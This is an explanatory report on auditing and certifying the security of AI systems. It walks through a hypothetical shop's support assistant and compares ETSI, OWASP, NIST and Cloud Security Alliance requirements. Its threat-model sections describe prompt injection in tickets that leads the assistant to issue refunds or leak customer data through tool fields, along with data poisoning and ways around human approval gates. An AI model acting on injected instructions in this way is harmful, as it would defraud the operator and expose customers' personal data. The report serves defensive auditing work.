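# Auditing and certifying the security of AI systems against requirements and baselines

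## What it means to audit and certify the security of an AI system

A security audit of an AI system is a systematic and documented comparison of evidence with requirements. The requirements are the conditions that the system and the organisation running it must meet to resist attack. The evidence consists of records, configurations, logs, interviews and test results. If an independent body finds that the requirements are met, it can certify the system by issuing a formal statement confirming this for a stated scope and period. Buyers and regulators rely on such statements because they can rarely inspect a supplier's systems themselves.

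Most of the method for auditing and certifying the security of AI systems is older than modern AI and comes from audits of information security and product safety. Auditors run into problems when they apply it to systems whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed.

### What an attacker can steal or alter

An AI system is a model together with the data, prompts, software, tools and infrastructure through which people use it. For example, a hypothetical online shop might run a customer-support assistant on a language model rented from a supplier. The shop's staff have written a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and connected the model to help articles, the order database and a tool that issues refunds.

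Each part is valuable to an attacker. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training data may hold personal or confidential records. The system prompt contains the shop's rules for the assistant, which an attacker could read or, with edit access, change. The connected tools may well be the most valuable part, since they give access to customers' records and to money. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists the data, the model, the training and deployment processes, and the surrounding software as components open to attack.

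Prompt injection is the attack most specific to systems like the shop's. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. This works because the application combines a trusted prompt and untrusted input into one text, and the model can't reliably tell which instructions it should follow. A customer can type the instructions directly into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead puts them in an email or web page that the assistant will read later.

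Data poisoning corrupts training or reference data to change how a model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, but a forged article in the shop's help collection can do similar damage without any training. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about its training data. Attackers usually steal weights by copying the files, perhaps with a stolen password or an employee's help. An attacker who cannot reach the files may try model extraction, which means working out details of the model's architecture or parameters, for instance from its answers to many queries.

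Security auditors know how to assess protection against file theft by checking access rights, encryption and who holds the keys. They have much less to check for prompt injection, because the attacker needs only the access that every customer already has.

### From a threat to a certificate

Suppose someone rewrites the system prompt so that the assistant approves refunds without looking at the order. This person might be an outsider with a stolen staff account or an employee in a hurry. Weeks later the shop notices the losses, and nobody can tell who changed the prompt or when.

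A requirement addresses this threat with a measure that somebody else can check. For example, ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) states that developers should have an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises.

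The shop then needs a control, which is a technical or organisational measure that meets the requirement. It might keep the prompt in a version-control repository, which preserves every earlier version of a file, and set up the live assistant to load its prompt only from there. The repository would then record who made each change, when they made it and a second person's approval.

The auditor then gathers evidence, starting with the log, and may trace several entries back to the person who approved each one. Because a change that bypassed the log would not appear in it, the auditor also compares the prompt in the live system with the newest recorded version and checks who has permission to delete entries. If the two texts match and the permissions are tight, the auditor concludes that the shop meets the requirement. If the live prompt contains a sentence that no entry explains, the auditor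 records a nonconformity, meaning a requirement that was not met, along with a correction and a deadline. A certifier repeats this for every requirement on the list, then reviews all the results before deciding whether to issue a certificate.

ETSI's provision uses "should", which in standards of this kind marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement. A shop with no prompt log would therefore not fail the standard for that reason alone. An auditor might still apply a neighbouring provision that uses "shall" for an audit trail covering the management of prompts over the system's life. A customer could also require the log by contract. So two auditors who both report on "the prompt log" may be holding the shop to different obligations.

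The log also doesn't prevent anything by itself. It lets the shop find and undo a bad change, and it may deter an insider. But an attacker who uses a customer's email to trick the assistant into issuing a refund never changes the system prompt, so the log would show nothing wrong. Meeting a requirement is evidence about the threat that requirement addresses, and how much a whole audit proves depends first on whether the right requirements were chosen.

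### Who does the checking

The vocabulary of auditing and certification comes from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020). Conformity assessment covers any procedure that shows whether an object meets specified requirements, and the standard classifies these procedures by the assessor's relation to the object.

When the shop checks its own assistant, the assessment is first-party, even if the shop hires a consultant to do the work under its control. When a customer checks a supplier, or sends a firm to do so on its behalf, the audit is second-party because the assessor has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

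A supplier's own staff know where the weak points are and can check them every week, but they also have reasons to judge themselves leniently. A large customer can examine the risks that worry it closely, but a supplier with several hundred customers cannot host an audit for each one. A third party can serve all of them with one result. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that hopes to keep a client can therefore be independent but become less impartial.

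An audit is the investigation, and an attestation is the formal statement that may follow it. An attestation is called a declaration if a first party makes it and a certification if a third party does. ISO/IEC offer no term for a customer's statement about a supplier. Accreditation is a third-party attestation about the assessor, in which an accreditation body formally recognises that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Accreditation to certify how companies manage information security is therefore no evidence of skill at attacking language models.

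CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, arranges these roles in a hierarchy. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 and assess the certifiers. The certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for products, processes and services, and assess the company. The company must meet the requirements that apply to the object under assessment. ISO writes many of these standards but certifies nobody. On its web page *Conformity assessment*, it tells companies to contact an external certification body, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another organisation.

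A statement of conformity conveys assurance, or justified confidence, that the object meets the specified requirements. ISO/IEC note that it does not by itself amount to a contractual or other legal guarantee. The body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

### What the certificate is about

Certificates also differ in whether they cover a management system, a product or a person. A management system is the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to direct and check an activity. If the shop's supplier holds a management-system certificate, a certifier has found that the company assigns responsibility for security, assesses its risks, handles incidents and corrects its mistakes. The certifier may not have tested the model with any hostile prompts. A product certificate would cover a particular version and configuration of the assistant itself. A certificate for a person, such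 as a security tester, records that they have shown a defined competence, and does not cover any system they later examine.

The history of medical devices suggests that certifying the product alone may not be enough. Under the EU's former directives, the assessment bodies that approved devices expected makers of software devices to have their full quality assurance system assessed, even where the law allowed other routes. According to CEN-CENELEC, the bodies reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the product gave too little assurance and assessors had to examine how the maker developed the software and monitored it after sale. Current law no longer makes full quality assurance mandatory for software devices, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of such devices that has taken a route without it.

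The argument is at least as strong for an AI system. A test of the assistant shows how one version behaved on the inputs tested, while an audit of the management system shows whether the shop is likely to notice when the next version behaves worse. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, so a buyer who receives a certificate should find out which kind it is based on.

### Why AI is harder to audit than ordinary software

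No software can be tested exhaustively, but AI is different partly because auditors can rely less on reading the code. In an ordinary program, an auditor can often find the few lines that block refunds above a certain sum, read them, and reason about every input at once. A language model has no such lines because its behaviour comes from billions of weights. The auditor has to sample its answers instead, and these can change with a harmless rewording of the question. Even the same question can produce different answers, because the model's words are commonly picked partly at random.

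Testing a sample of attacks can miss a vulnerability. If one kind of injection succeeds once in 200 attempts, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no success at all. Even this calculation overstates how reliable the test is, because a real attacker keeps rewording whatever nearly worked instead of drawing attempts at random. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats this uncertainty as something to measure. In its account, a successful audit would quantify the risk for each criterion, and developers would use that figure when they next update the model.

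Updates are the other difficulty. The owner of ordinary software usually knows which lines changed and can focus testing there. The shop's assistant changes when staff edit the system prompt, when someone adds help articles, and when the supplier replaces the model behind the same web address. In the last case, last month's tests were run on a different system, even though the shop changed nothing. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The provision sets no threshold for "major", which leaves much to judgement, because a one-line edit to a prompt can matter more than a new model.

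An audit result therefore needs something like an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "validity period" for an explicit time during which a finding counts as valid, on the understanding that people will revisit it sooner if a change in the system undermines its assumptions. In conformity assessment, the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid have long been called surveillance, but the shop may edit its prompt several times between checks. Some auditors look instead to the continuous monitoring used in finance and medicine.

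### Where the present baselines came from

A baseline is the minimum set of requirements that every system of a given kind should meet. Today's European baseline for AI security traces back to the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the document, and NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* counted 18 countries. There were more organisations than countries because some countries signed through several agencies. The guidelines covered design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had warned that summer about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems in years to come.

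The guidelines gave developers suggested behaviours and considerations, which are useful to engineers but hard to audit against, because an auditor needs statements that are either true or false of a system. The UK government then drafted a code of practice based on the guidelines and consulted on it from May to August 2024. Eighty per cent of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January 2025, was voluntary, but it had numbered provisions, each with a "shall" or "should", and it listed the parties mainly responsible under each principle. It also added a fifth phase, the end of a system's life, which covers secure disposal of the data and the model.

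The government had always meant the code to become an international standard, and it submitted the text to ETSI's committee on securing AI. In April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, which has 13 principles and 72 separate items that an organisation can track. A guide with worked examples followed in May. From September to December national standards organisations considered a revised version and voted to make it a European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. As a result, national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

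The wording changed little between the British code and the European Standard. The provision on the prompt log (8.3 in the code, 5.2.4-3 in the standard) differs only in that developers "may" share the log with operators and users in the code and "can" in the standard.

Europe agreed on security requirements for AI systems before it had finished agreeing on a common method for checking them. ETSI refers readers of the standard to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against it. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association.

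## Setting the scope and identifying the threats

The first job in an audit is to write down exactly what the auditors will examine. The invented online shop and its support assistant resemble a scenario in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in which a small retailer uses a chatbot to answer shopping queries and track orders. The shop's assistant does more than that chatbot. It reads customers' tickets, searches the customer records and drafts replies for staff to send, and it can issue refunds of up to 50 euros without anyone's approval. The host, which supplies the model, runs it on its own servers.

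"The support assistant" could mean the model, the shop's software around it, or everything that affects what customers receive. An auditor who examines only the model may miss faults elsewhere in the system that cause it to give money away.

### Drawing the boundary

The shop starts by identifying each part precisely enough that an auditor could tell if someone had swapped it. It identifies the model by the host's exact version label and the settings the shop sends with each request, and the system prompt by its version number in the repository. The scope record lists the three data stores (tickets, customer records and help articles) and who can write to each. It also lists each tool, the account the tool uses, and that account's rights in the customer database or the payment system. The record includes both environments, a test copy and the live system, and every difference between them.

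The shop can find the boundary by working backwards from a refund and listing everything that could have changed the outcome: the ticket, the prompt, the model, a help article about returns, the refund tool's code, and any staff account that can edit one of these. Each item belongs either inside the boundary or on a list of exclusions.

ETSI requires organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, including the connections between them. People tend to forget some of these connections. The assistant, for example, depends on an access key for the host's service and probably on an open-source library that passes the model's requests to the tools. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says AI supply chains depend on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. The shop rents its computing capacity, rents or downloads most of its models and libraries, and owns much of the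 data that the assistant uses.

Each exclusion needs a reason that someone can check. The shop might exclude the product-recommendation model on its website because it shares no data or accounts with the assistant, which an auditor can test. It might also exclude the host's data centres because it has no access to them. That is a fair reason not to inspect them, but the risk remains, so the record should also list the evidence the shop relies on instead. Any later certificate will cover only what is inside this boundary.

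The choice of guidance can narrow the scope by accident. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, from an open security community, deliberately covers threats to AI-specific assets and leaves the protection of other assets, such as a user database, to other resources. A shop that used it as its only checklist would leave out its customer records, which are probably the most sensitive data its assistant can reach.

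### Who is responsible for what

ETSI's standard gives most duties to three roles. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator deploys the system in its own infrastructure or maintains it, and a Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data the system needs. One organisation can hold several roles.

The host is a Developer because it made the model, and the shop is a System Operator. The shop is also a Developer because it adapted a system when it wrote a prompt and attached a refund tool. If the shop overlooked this role and saw itself only as the host's customer, nobody would keep the prompt log, because ETSI addresses that provision to Developers and the host does not know who at the shop edited the prompt. There are at least two Data Custodians, the host for the training data and the shop for its tickets, records and articles.

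The shop itself can read the assistant's prompt, list its tools' permissions and see who changed the help articles. It can also attack the model through the connection the assistant uses. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. But the shop can't see how the host protects the weights, where the training data came from, or which of the host's employees can read incoming tickets. It must rely on documents for this information, such as the host's test reports, its contract and any certificate that covers the hosting service.

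ETSI's guide advises a business in this position to ask its model and cloud providers for evidence that they comply with the standard, though a small shop may get little in reply. The standard obliges the shop to carry out due diligence on the host but only recommends that it ensure the host complies, so the shop could meet its obligation by asking good questions even if the answers are poor. However, the standard requires Developers, including the host, to tell System Operators about threats they can't resolve, and prompt injection is surely one of these. The shop can ask for that notice and build its threat model on it.

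### A short threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. ETSI recommends that it address AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. These three attacks matter mostly to the host, because the shop doesn't train any models. A threat model that covered only these three would also miss prompt injection.

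In a more useful exercise from ETSI's guide, the shop lists every integration with its permissions, gives the list to a security specialist, and asks what harm the specialist could do to the shop with those permissions. The guide also suggests examining what would happen if the integrations ran in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. The specialist assumes that an attacker controls the model, so nobody needs to predict the model's behavior.

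The next step is to ask who could be in that position. A new draft of NIST's catalogue of attacks, published in November, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Hamin, 2026). For the shop, capability best distinguishes the possible attackers, because anyone can send a ticket, a few employees can edit the prompt, and hardly anyone can get into the host's servers. The shop's first threat model might contain five paths.

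| Attack path | Consequence | Likelihood | Kind of requirement that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer puts instructions in a ticket, and the assistant issues an undeserved refund | Up to 50 euros per refund, many times over | High | Minimal tool permissions, with limits outside the model |
| Instructions in a ticket make the assistant copy another customer's details into a reply | Breach of personal data | Medium | Limits on which records the assistant can read |
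| Someone with editing rights plants a false help article | Fraudulent advice to every customer who asks about that subject | Low to medium | Version control and approval for reference data |
| An intruder with a stolen staff account rewrites the prompt or raises the refund limit | Losses until someone notices | Medium | Secure login, access control and change logs |
| An intruder or employee at the host reads the shop's tickets or alters the model | Breach of everything the shop sends, or changed behaviour | Low, though the shop has little to go on | Due diligence and contract terms for suppliers |

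These likelihoods are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably rate some of them one step higher or lower. The refund path ranks highest because it needs no special access and gives the attacker cash. The 50-euro limit applies to each ticket, so 200 successful tickets would still cost the shop 10,000 euros.

The refund limit is more secure in the refund tool's own code than in the system prompt. An attacker who can override the prompt can override an instruction never to refund more than 50 euros, whereas code that rejects larger sums will do so however the model behaves. OWASP AI Exchange warns that developers of agents, AI systems that take actions, tend to rely on instructions to the model for access control, and advises building it into the architecture instead. The shop's tool should therefore check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that nobody has already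 refunded it, and should stop issuing refunds after a set daily total. ETSI's matching provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function.

The second path requires three conditions, which the OWASP AI Exchange calls the "lethal trifecta": the attacker can get text in front of the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and the model can send data out. Tickets meet the first condition and the record search meets the second. The third seems harder to meet because a staff member reads each draft before sending it, but that person may be approving forty drafts an hour and could miss a leak. Limiting the search tool to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket would be a sounder fix. The attacker could then extract only their own data, if the shop has verified who they are.

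The stolen account is becoming more likely, which is a reason not to leave it to the ordinary security team, even though the attack doesn't target the language model. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 1 December, reports numerous incidents in the United States in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The techniques and vulnerabilities were familiar, but the attackers worked faster and could go after more organisations, perhaps including some that were once too small to bother with.

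### Using ATLAS and the OWASP lists

A team that relies only on attack paths it thinks up itself will miss some. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue that groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, privilege escalation and exfiltration (the theft of data).

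The refund path corresponds to a technique called AI Agent Tool Invocation, and the leak of customer details corresponds to *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The MITRE D3FEND entry for the second technique explains that an attacker can encode sensitive information in the inputs to any tool that writes something, as part of an action that seems legitimate. For example, the refund tool might have a free-text field for the reason, which the customer then sees in a confirmation email. Another customer's address could leak through that field without any member of staff seeing a draft, a route the shop's threat model missed because it had only considered replies.

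ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity rating. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the lowest level, Feasible, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next level is Demonstrated, and the highest, Realized, covers techniques seen in real attacks. An unofficial copy of the catalogue from April 2026 rates the data leak technique Realized (insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*) and the refund fraud technique Demonstrated (insidejob's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*). On maturity alone, the data leak would rank above the refund fraud. The shop can still justify the opposite order, because maturity reflects what has happened anywhere, while likelihood depends on who can reach this assistant and what they stand to gain.

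The catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one phase of joint work with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now issues releases monthly. A threat model should therefore state which release it is based on. For the stolen account, the shop would use ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of attacks on computer systems.

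OWASP's lists are much shorter. OWASP (2026) published the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August, based on research into thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. ReversingLabs, a security company, notes that excessive agency ranked sixth in 2025. The shop's five paths cover these three risks but not the sixth item, unbounded consumption. For example, someone could submit thousands of very long tickets and leave the shop with the host's bill. The shop should add this path and a requirement to limit use.

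A separate list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, is relevant because the assistant takes actions as well as writing text. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the risks, which fairly describes the problem of the hurried employee approving drafts. With this list, OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The shop might have the assistant propose refunds and leave the payment to a person, which would take staff time but make the first path much harder.

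None of these lists can serve as the scope of an audit. OWASP AI Exchange describes a top ten as mainly a tool for awareness, and the one for language models as intentionally incomplete. But an auditor can reasonably ask the shop to explain why a listed item doesn't apply to it.

### How scoping goes wrong

Suppose the auditors test a copy of the assistant in which the shop has disabled the refund tool so that testers can't move real money. They send hundreds of malicious tickets, and none produces a refund. This result doesn't show whether the same tickets would produce refunds in the live system, where the tool is enabled. The auditors can discover the mistake by comparing exported lists of tools and permissions from both environments, or by finding a refund in the live logs, since the test copy could not have issued one. Connecting the test copy's refund tool to a dummy payment account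 would fix the problem.

A change of model is harder to see, especially if the shop requests the model by a general name that always leads to the host's newest version. ETSI requires Developers to publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any alteration, for the model files they hand over. The shop never receives a file, so it has nothing to check against a hash. ETSI recommends that Developers offer versioned connections and preview access to new models, but a host can decline and still meet every mandatory provision. The shop may therefore not learn of a change in advance, even though as a System Operator it must tell its users before it updates a model.

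The shop should therefore request a fixed version where the host offers one, and log the version label returned with each answer. These steps may still miss a change to the filters that the host runs around the model. Repeating a fixed set of test attacks every day gives some independent warning, provided the set is large enough. If a change raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 5%, 20 independent attempts will still all fail about 36% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for 100 attempts. When the results shift, the shop has to work out which of the audit's findings still hold.

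Errors in recorded permissions are easy to miss. The scope record may repeat a statement from the design document that the record search returns one customer's data, when the account the search uses can read the whole database. The auditor should ask for the database's own list of permissions instead of the design document, because only that list shows what the account can read.

Each firm can also assume the other is responsible for a control. For example, the host may assume its customers screen incoming text for injected instructions, while the shop assumes the host does. Each firm's documents can look complete when read alone. The gap appears when an auditor goes through the attack paths one at a time, asks who operates each control, and nobody at either firm can name a person.

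## Choosing a set of security requirements

The shop needs requirements that address the attacks in its threat model and that an auditor can mark as met or unmet. It will have to write a few itself, at least for its refund tool, but most organisations start from a published catalogue. A catalogue usually covers attacks that the organisation hasn't thought of, and customers who know the catalogue can compare two suppliers without learning each one's private rules.

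### One baseline for every system

EN 304 223, ETSI's European Standard, is the natural place for a European company to start. It covers an AI system from design to disposal in five phases, with 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 only a "should".

| Phase | Principles | With a "shall" | With only a "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, design for security, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
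| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with end-users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

ETSI lists the roles that most of its principles mainly apply to. Eight principles apply to Developers and System Operators. Three more (awareness, assets and the supply chain) apply to Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians, and the one on documentation applies mainly to Developers. No role is listed for the principle on communication, but all its provisions apply to System Operators. An auditor is better off going by the individual provisions, which can be narrower than their principle. For example, the monitoring principle applies to Developers and System Operators, but only System Operators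 have to keep logs.

Four of the 49 mandatory provisions also contain a "should", so an auditor has to separate the requirement from the recommendation in each. For example, Developers must keep an audit trail of their system design, but ETSI only recommends that they show the documentation to the System Operators who depend on it.

Many of the recommendations concern finding weaknesses in a system. Developers and System Operators "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1). Developers "should" test again after a major update (5.4.1-2) and share their test findings with System Operators. The only "shall" on monitoring requires System Operators to log system and user actions. Analysing the logs is only a recommendation, so an operator that never reads its logs would still meet the requirement.

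ETSI probably kept these items optional so that small companies could reach the baseline, since good independent testers are expensive. Other provisions, which are mandatory, partly make up for this. The shop must test the assistant before deploying it and must re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use, which arguably include new model versions from the host. But a rewritten system prompt is not a released model, so a shop could change its refund rules without a new security test and still conform.

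Some of the mandatory wording is also very broad. Developers and System Operators must make sure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No assistant that reads customers' tickets could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because nobody knows how to stop every prompt injection. ETSI warns in a later provision that AI systems still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied controls. The auditor and the shop therefore have to agree on how much resistance is enough before the auditor can judge whether the assistant meets the provision.

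EN 304 223 doesn't divide its requirements into levels. A shop's AI assistant and a hospital's diagnostic system face the same 49 mandatory provisions, except for conditional ones that don't apply to them. System Operators can still adjust for risk, because they must apply controls to the risks they find but may consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing those controls. So two shops with the same weakness could choose different controls and both conform.

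### Requirements in three levels

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* works at a much finer grain. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters:

- Three chapters cover where models come from: training data, the model's lifecycle and the supply chain.
- Three cover how the model handles what it receives and produces: input validation, model behaviour and output, and robustness against adversarial attacks.
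- Four cover the surrounding machinery: infrastructure, access control, memory and databases, and monitoring.
- Two cover agents. One of these deals with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data.

OWASP deliberately left out governance and risk assessment methods, and refers readers to other documents for these, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for management systems.

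Requirement C9.4.3 in version 1.0 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credentials are the keys and passwords an agent uses to identify itself to other systems. An auditor can check this in minutes by comparing the schedule with the dates the keys changed. ETSI's nearest provision requires the shop to evaluate its access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures", which leaves open what is appropriate. Precise wording doesn't make a requirement strict, however, since a shop that changes its keys every five years on a defined schedule still meets C9.4.3.

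Every AISVS requirement has a level. OWASP intends Level 1 for all AI applications, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing systems and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other environments where operators expect sophisticated attackers. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least Level 2.

A draft of the chapter on agents from April 2026, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows how the levels build on each other. Suppose the shop's assistant asks to refund 60 euros, which is above its limit:

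- At Level 1, the software that runs the agent must block a "privileged or irreversible" action until a person approves it.
- At Level 2, the approver must see the complete action, including the recipient and the amount. The approval must be cryptographically bound to those details, work only once and expire after a set time.
- At Level 3, where it is possible to undo an action, the shop must have defined and tested a way to do so.

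The Level 1 gate would stop a simple injected instruction if the approver spots it. The Level 2 rules guard against an attacker who knows about the gate and tries to get around it, for instance by getting approval for 60 euros and then changing the amount to 600, or by using one approval twice. The draft chapter has 45 requirements, of which 12 are at Level 1, 22 at Level 2 and 11 at Level 3. A team that moved from Level 1 to Level 2 would go from 12 requirements to 34.

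OWASP changed both wording and numbers before publication. In the draft, 9.4.3 required tamper-evident audit logs. The rule on credentials was 9.4.4, a Level 3 requirement that also called for rotation at signs of compromise and for rapid revocation. A contract that cites "C9.4.3" without a version could refer to either the credentials rule or the logging rule, so OWASP recommends writing "v1.0-C9.4.3". The topics seem to have changed less. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard reports that the published chapter on agents covers human approval for high-impact actions, limits on execution, and ways to shut an agent down. Beard works for LRQA, a firm that sells security testing, and argues that with AISVS "AI security is becoming measurable". This is true in the limited sense that a company can count the requirements it meets, but the count doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

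AISVS also has a research wiki, which may be as useful to an auditor as the standard itself. For every requirement, the wiki lists the attacks the requirement addresses, concrete audit steps, and known gaps, including how mature the available tools are.

### Adapting a general catalogue

The US standards agency NIST instead uses control overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of controls to one technology or setting. The catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, is a large set of security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind, and assessors use these controls as requirements. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers select controls from the catalogue, modify them for the risks at hand, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan. An organisation that already has staff and assessors for SP 800-53 can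 extend their work to AI systems instead of starting again.

NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI such as an assistant, predictive AI, a single AI agent, several agents working together, and the work of AI developers. The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline issued in January, which covers only predictive AI (NIST, 2026). It applies the overlay to a company using sensor data to predict when its machines will fail and to an employer screening job applicants' CVs. For each control, NIST proposes to state the relevant phases of the AI lifecycle, the assumptions, the adaptations, and the matching attack in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Listing the matching attack would let an organisation go directly from its threat model to the controls.

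The outline contains eleven sample controls and lists 48 more that NIST might include. In all eleven samples, NIST adapts the explanatory discussion but keeps the wording of the requirement. In one, on vulnerability scanning, it also sets a value. For the control on least privilege, for example, the new discussion explains that models and data pipelines, like people, should have only the access they need. This approach works well where the old requirement fits, but prompt injection will be harder to cover, because a control written for ordinary input fields assumes that software can tell valid input from invalid. NIST has asked reviewers whether it should add entirely new controls.

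The overlays also assume that the organisation has already implemented the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems, the middle of three impact levels. They can be short only because that baseline already covers most of what is needed, and a small organisation is unlikely to have it in place. NIST has invited comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it.

None of the five overlays has appeared, even as a draft. NIST had planned to release a general volume and the predictive overlay for comment by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order in September had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". After that update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered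 only the concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST plans to release the generative AI overlay third and the agent overlay last, so the shop may wait some time for the two it could use.

A second NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), is intended for managers who set priorities. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It covers attacks that use AI, defences that use AI, and the security of AI systems. The last area would include the shop, since customer service is one of the draft's examples, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

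NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that the draft attracted more than 1,400 comments. NIST held three working sessions on revisions in April and May, and had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". An organisation can use the preliminary draft to look for gaps in its plans, but promising a customer conformity with it would be unwise because the text may change substantially.

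### Catalogues for auditors and for platforms

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes with instructions for checking each control, written separately for different kinds of company. Its control on remediation calls for a corrective action plan that addresses audit findings according to risk. Under the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, the auditor tracks how the company sorts, assigns and fixes problems, then confirms the fixes. EN 304 223 has no provision on correcting audit findings, so the shop could borrow the Matrix's control. The Matrix is probably most useful to companies that sell software to large businesses, whose purchasing departments may already use the Alliance's documents for cloud services.

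The host needs requirements for a part of the system that the shop never sees. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), also known as TS 104 033, is for designers of the data-centre or edge computers that run models. A platform must start up with a secure boot process, which checks that nobody has altered the system software. It must prohibit remote logins with full administrator rights, and it must keep customers who share a processor from using each other's allotted resources. The document only recommends some measures that matter to the shop, such as that a platform "should" be able to verify that a model is intact before running it and prevent changes to log entries. The shop can ask the host which of these requirements its platform meets.

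| Catalogue | Object | Specificity | Levels | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems and the organisations behind them | Medium to low | None, only "shall" and "should" | Mixed; many provisions need a threshold first |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | The technical parts of an AI application | High | Three, by risk | High, though the organisation sets some of the values |
| NIST overlays (COSIS) | Information systems that include AI | Medium, with guidance for each use | Assume the moderate baseline | Existing assessment methods should carry over |
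| NIST Cyber AI Profile | An organisation's cybersecurity programme | Low | None comparable to AISVS | Low, since it sets out outcomes |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Organisations that supply AI services | Medium | Guidelines differ by role | Good for processes, with audit steps supplied |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | The computing platform under the model | Medium to high | None, only "shall" and "should" | Good, for someone with access to the platform |

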